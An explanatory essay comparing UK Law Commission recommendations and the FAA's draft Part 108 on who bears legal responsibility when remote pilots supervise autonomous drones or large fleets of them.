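The Law Commission did not recommend a maximum number of drones per pilot. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* reports that more respondents favoured a limit than opposed one, but that most of those in favour did not propose a fixed figure. The Commission wants the Authority to set the number case by case. This seems right because the estimates vary so much with the aircraft and the task. But an application should probably have to cover the pilot's workload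 in a storm as well as on an average day, which is easier to manage.

### Changing from one legal category to the other

A drone might also be remotely piloted for part of a flight and autonomous for the rest. For example, a person might be able to intervene while the drone is over a city but not once it is over the sea. The Commission found very little discussion of this in the industry and did not recommend allowing it yet. If the government does allow it, the Commission wants the rules to state the conditions for transferring control and who is legally responsible before, during and after the transfer.

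The hardest case is an unplanned transfer. The definition, read literally, seems to make a drone autonomous as soon as its control link fails, because the remote pilot can no longer intervene. It would be odd for a ten-second outage to end the pilot's responsibility, or for a company to escape its pilot's duties by using a cheap, unreliable radio. But it would be unfair to blame the pilot for a choice the drone made during the outage. A sensible rule would keep the pilot responsible for the instructions loaded beforehand and make the company responsible for how the drone carried them out.

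Continental Europe starts from the same rules as Britain, which inherited its drone rules from two European Union regulations of 2019 and kept them in its own law. They define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, but do not cover changing between this and flight in which the pilot can. For an autonomous flight, they require the operator (the company or person that runs the flights) to allocate the remote pilot's duties to somebody. The Commission saw a problem with this requirement, because it is hard to make someone responsible for avoiding a collision when nobody can steer.

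Its answer was to turn these duties into requirements on the aircraft. In the "specific" category, which covers flights of moderate risk, the operator of an autonomous drone would have to use one that can avoid crewed aircraft, keep to its authorised limits, and stop a flight that has become dangerous. This makes more sense than making an employee responsible for something they cannot do. It also means that the operator has to be able to demonstrate the authority on board.

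### Part 108

The United States has proposed to do without the remote pilot. In August 2025 the FAA published a draft of Part 108, its rule for flying drones that nobody on the ground can see directly. In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency said the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes drones of up to 1,320 pounds, flying at or below 400 feet, for deliveries, surveys, farming and other work. Operators with small, lower-risk fleets would need a permit, and others a certificate. A certified operator would need an operations supervisor, responsible for the overall safety of the operation, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither position would require a pilot's certificate. The FAA would consider requests to fly several drones at once on a case-by-case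 basis, which is close to the Law Commission's approach.

A British remote pilot and an American flight coordinator could watch identical drones on identical screens, but only the British one would have a pilot's legal duties. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the American proposal would make the company responsible for compliance, whereas Part 107 makes the individual responsible.

According to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (DLA Piper, 2025), many commenters objected that the draft would let coordinators give only high-level commands through an automated system and would not let them fly a drone by hand. They argued that this removes human intervention as a last safeguard and would ground existing businesses whose skilled pilots keep direct control.

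This objection is weak for a fleet of 100, because a coordinator who takes manual control of one drone stops supervising the other 99. It is much stronger when an inspection company sends one pilot with one drone to examine a bridge, because the pilot has time to fly and may see a loose cable that the software has missed. A rule could allow manual control for one drone at a time and require automation for larger numbers.

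The draft would also require drones to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position by a system called ADS-B. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft without ADS-B would have to give way to the drone, which its pilot might not be able to do. DLA Piper reports complaints that the draft also forbids drones to broadcast by ADS-B, so the pilot would have to avoid a small object that is hard to see and sends no signal the pilot's equipment could pick up. Ryan notes exceptions near airports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the draft in January 2026.

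The FAA missed its 7 December 2026 deadline for the final Part 108 rule, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since 10 July. Until it is published, American operators remain under Part 107 and its waivers.

### Who answers for the drone's decision

Suppose a delivery drone meets a strong headwind and calculates that it cannot get home. It is authorised to choose an emergency landing site, and it selects a car park. It warns the supervisor that it will land in 30 seconds, then hits a cyclist. The supervisor was busy with another drone for two minutes and did not see the warning.

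In Britain, the owner of an aircraft, or a company that leases it long term, is strictly liable for injury and damage to people on the ground. The cyclist therefore should not have to prove that anybody was at fault, or find out whether the person or the software chose the car park. The Law Commission expects strict liability to keep working for remotely piloted and autonomous drones.

Who broke a safety rule is a separate matter, and the answer depends on the legal category of the flight.

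| | Remotely piloted flight in Britain | Autonomous flight in Britain, as the Law Commission recommends | The American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching | Has a pilot's duties, even if the drone flies itself | Has no power to intervene, so is not a pilot | Flight coordinator, who intervenes if necessary |
| Operator | Follows its authorisation and maintains the drone | Takes on more of the pilot's duties, and has to use a drone that can meet the safety requirements | Has to make sure that the operation complies |
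| Manufacturer | May face claims for negligence or a defective product | The same | Tests the drone against industry standards and sets its operating limits |

The supervisor in the example was able to intervene in the legal sense, and so was the drone's pilot under British rules. Breaking aviation safety rules can be a crime. Prosecutions are rare, but the Commission found the offence needlessly complicated and its defences unclear, which matters to a supervisor with 100 drones. It recommended reform.

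The manufacturer may have made the most important mistake, for example by training the landing software on pictures of empty car parks. The injured cyclist, or a company trying to recover what it has paid, could sue the manufacturer for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Commission thought advances in AI meant these laws needed a wider review, and it began a separate project on product liability in 2025. The Commission expects that manufacturers may face more of these claims as automation takes over more decisions.

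All of this depends on good records. The Commission wants to require flight data recorders on autonomous drones. The FAA's draft would require operators to record each flight's path and the names of the staff assigned to it. In a large fleet, one person's name would appear on a hundred flights at once, which would not show whether that person had any chance to act. The records should also show which alerts were open on the supervisor's screen and what the supervisor was doing at the time.

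### A person with the blame and no power

The objection to keeping a legal pilot in charge of a large fleet is that the pilot takes the blame for decisions they have little authority over. The company chooses the software and the number of drones, and the drone chooses which car park to land in. The pilot has 30 seconds to object, while looking at something else.

The Law Commission argues that making one person responsible makes the law clear, and that clarity helps safety. This argument has some merit, because when several people share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked the battery. The Commission would even make the remote pilot of a future air taxi responsible for making sure passengers wear seat belts, although the pilot would be elsewhere and there might be no crew on board. That may be workable for one aircraft with a camera in the cabin, because the pilot can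 refuse to take off until everyone is strapped in. Holding the pilot responsible is harder to defend when something happens in the air and leaves no time to intervene.

It would be fairer to judge each decision separately. A supervisor who sent out 100 drones after reading a forecast of thunderstorms knew the risk and could have waited, and should answer for that decision. The supervisor should also answer for ignoring an alarm for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon, but not for the thirtieth drone in the queue after the storm arrives.

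The American proposal deals with the problem by moving the duty to comply to the company. This makes sense because the company decides how many drones each person watches, so it should be responsible if the number is too high. It can also insure itself, hire more staff or buy better aircraft, none of which an employee can do. The British government's review of insurance for new kinds of aircraft had not specifically considered one pilot flying several at once, and the Commission recommended adding it.

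But a company may have less power than this suggests. If it buys its drones from a manufacturer that keeps the software secret, it may understand the landing logic no better than the British Army understood Watchkeeper's. Making the company responsible then helps mainly if it can recover the money from the manufacturer or refuse to buy without seeing the evidence.

Moving responsibility to the company can also make it harder for the person at the screen to refuse an unsafe flight. A licensed pilot who is personally responsible for a flight has a strong reason to refuse if it is unsafe, and can cite a legal duty when a manager objects. A coordinator with no certificate, whose employer carries the responsibility, has weaker grounds for refusing and may accept another 20 drones if the manager adds them on a busy Friday evening.

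The company could be responsible for the software and the ratio of drones to supervisors, while the supervisor keeps the right to reduce the load by stopping departures or passing drones to a colleague. The supervisor would not need permission, and the company could not punish anyone for using this right. The software could also stop departures itself if, for example, three alerts went unanswered for a minute. The supervisor would then be responsible for using a power they have in practice, before a queue forms, and not for 100 emergency landings that one person could never have supervised.
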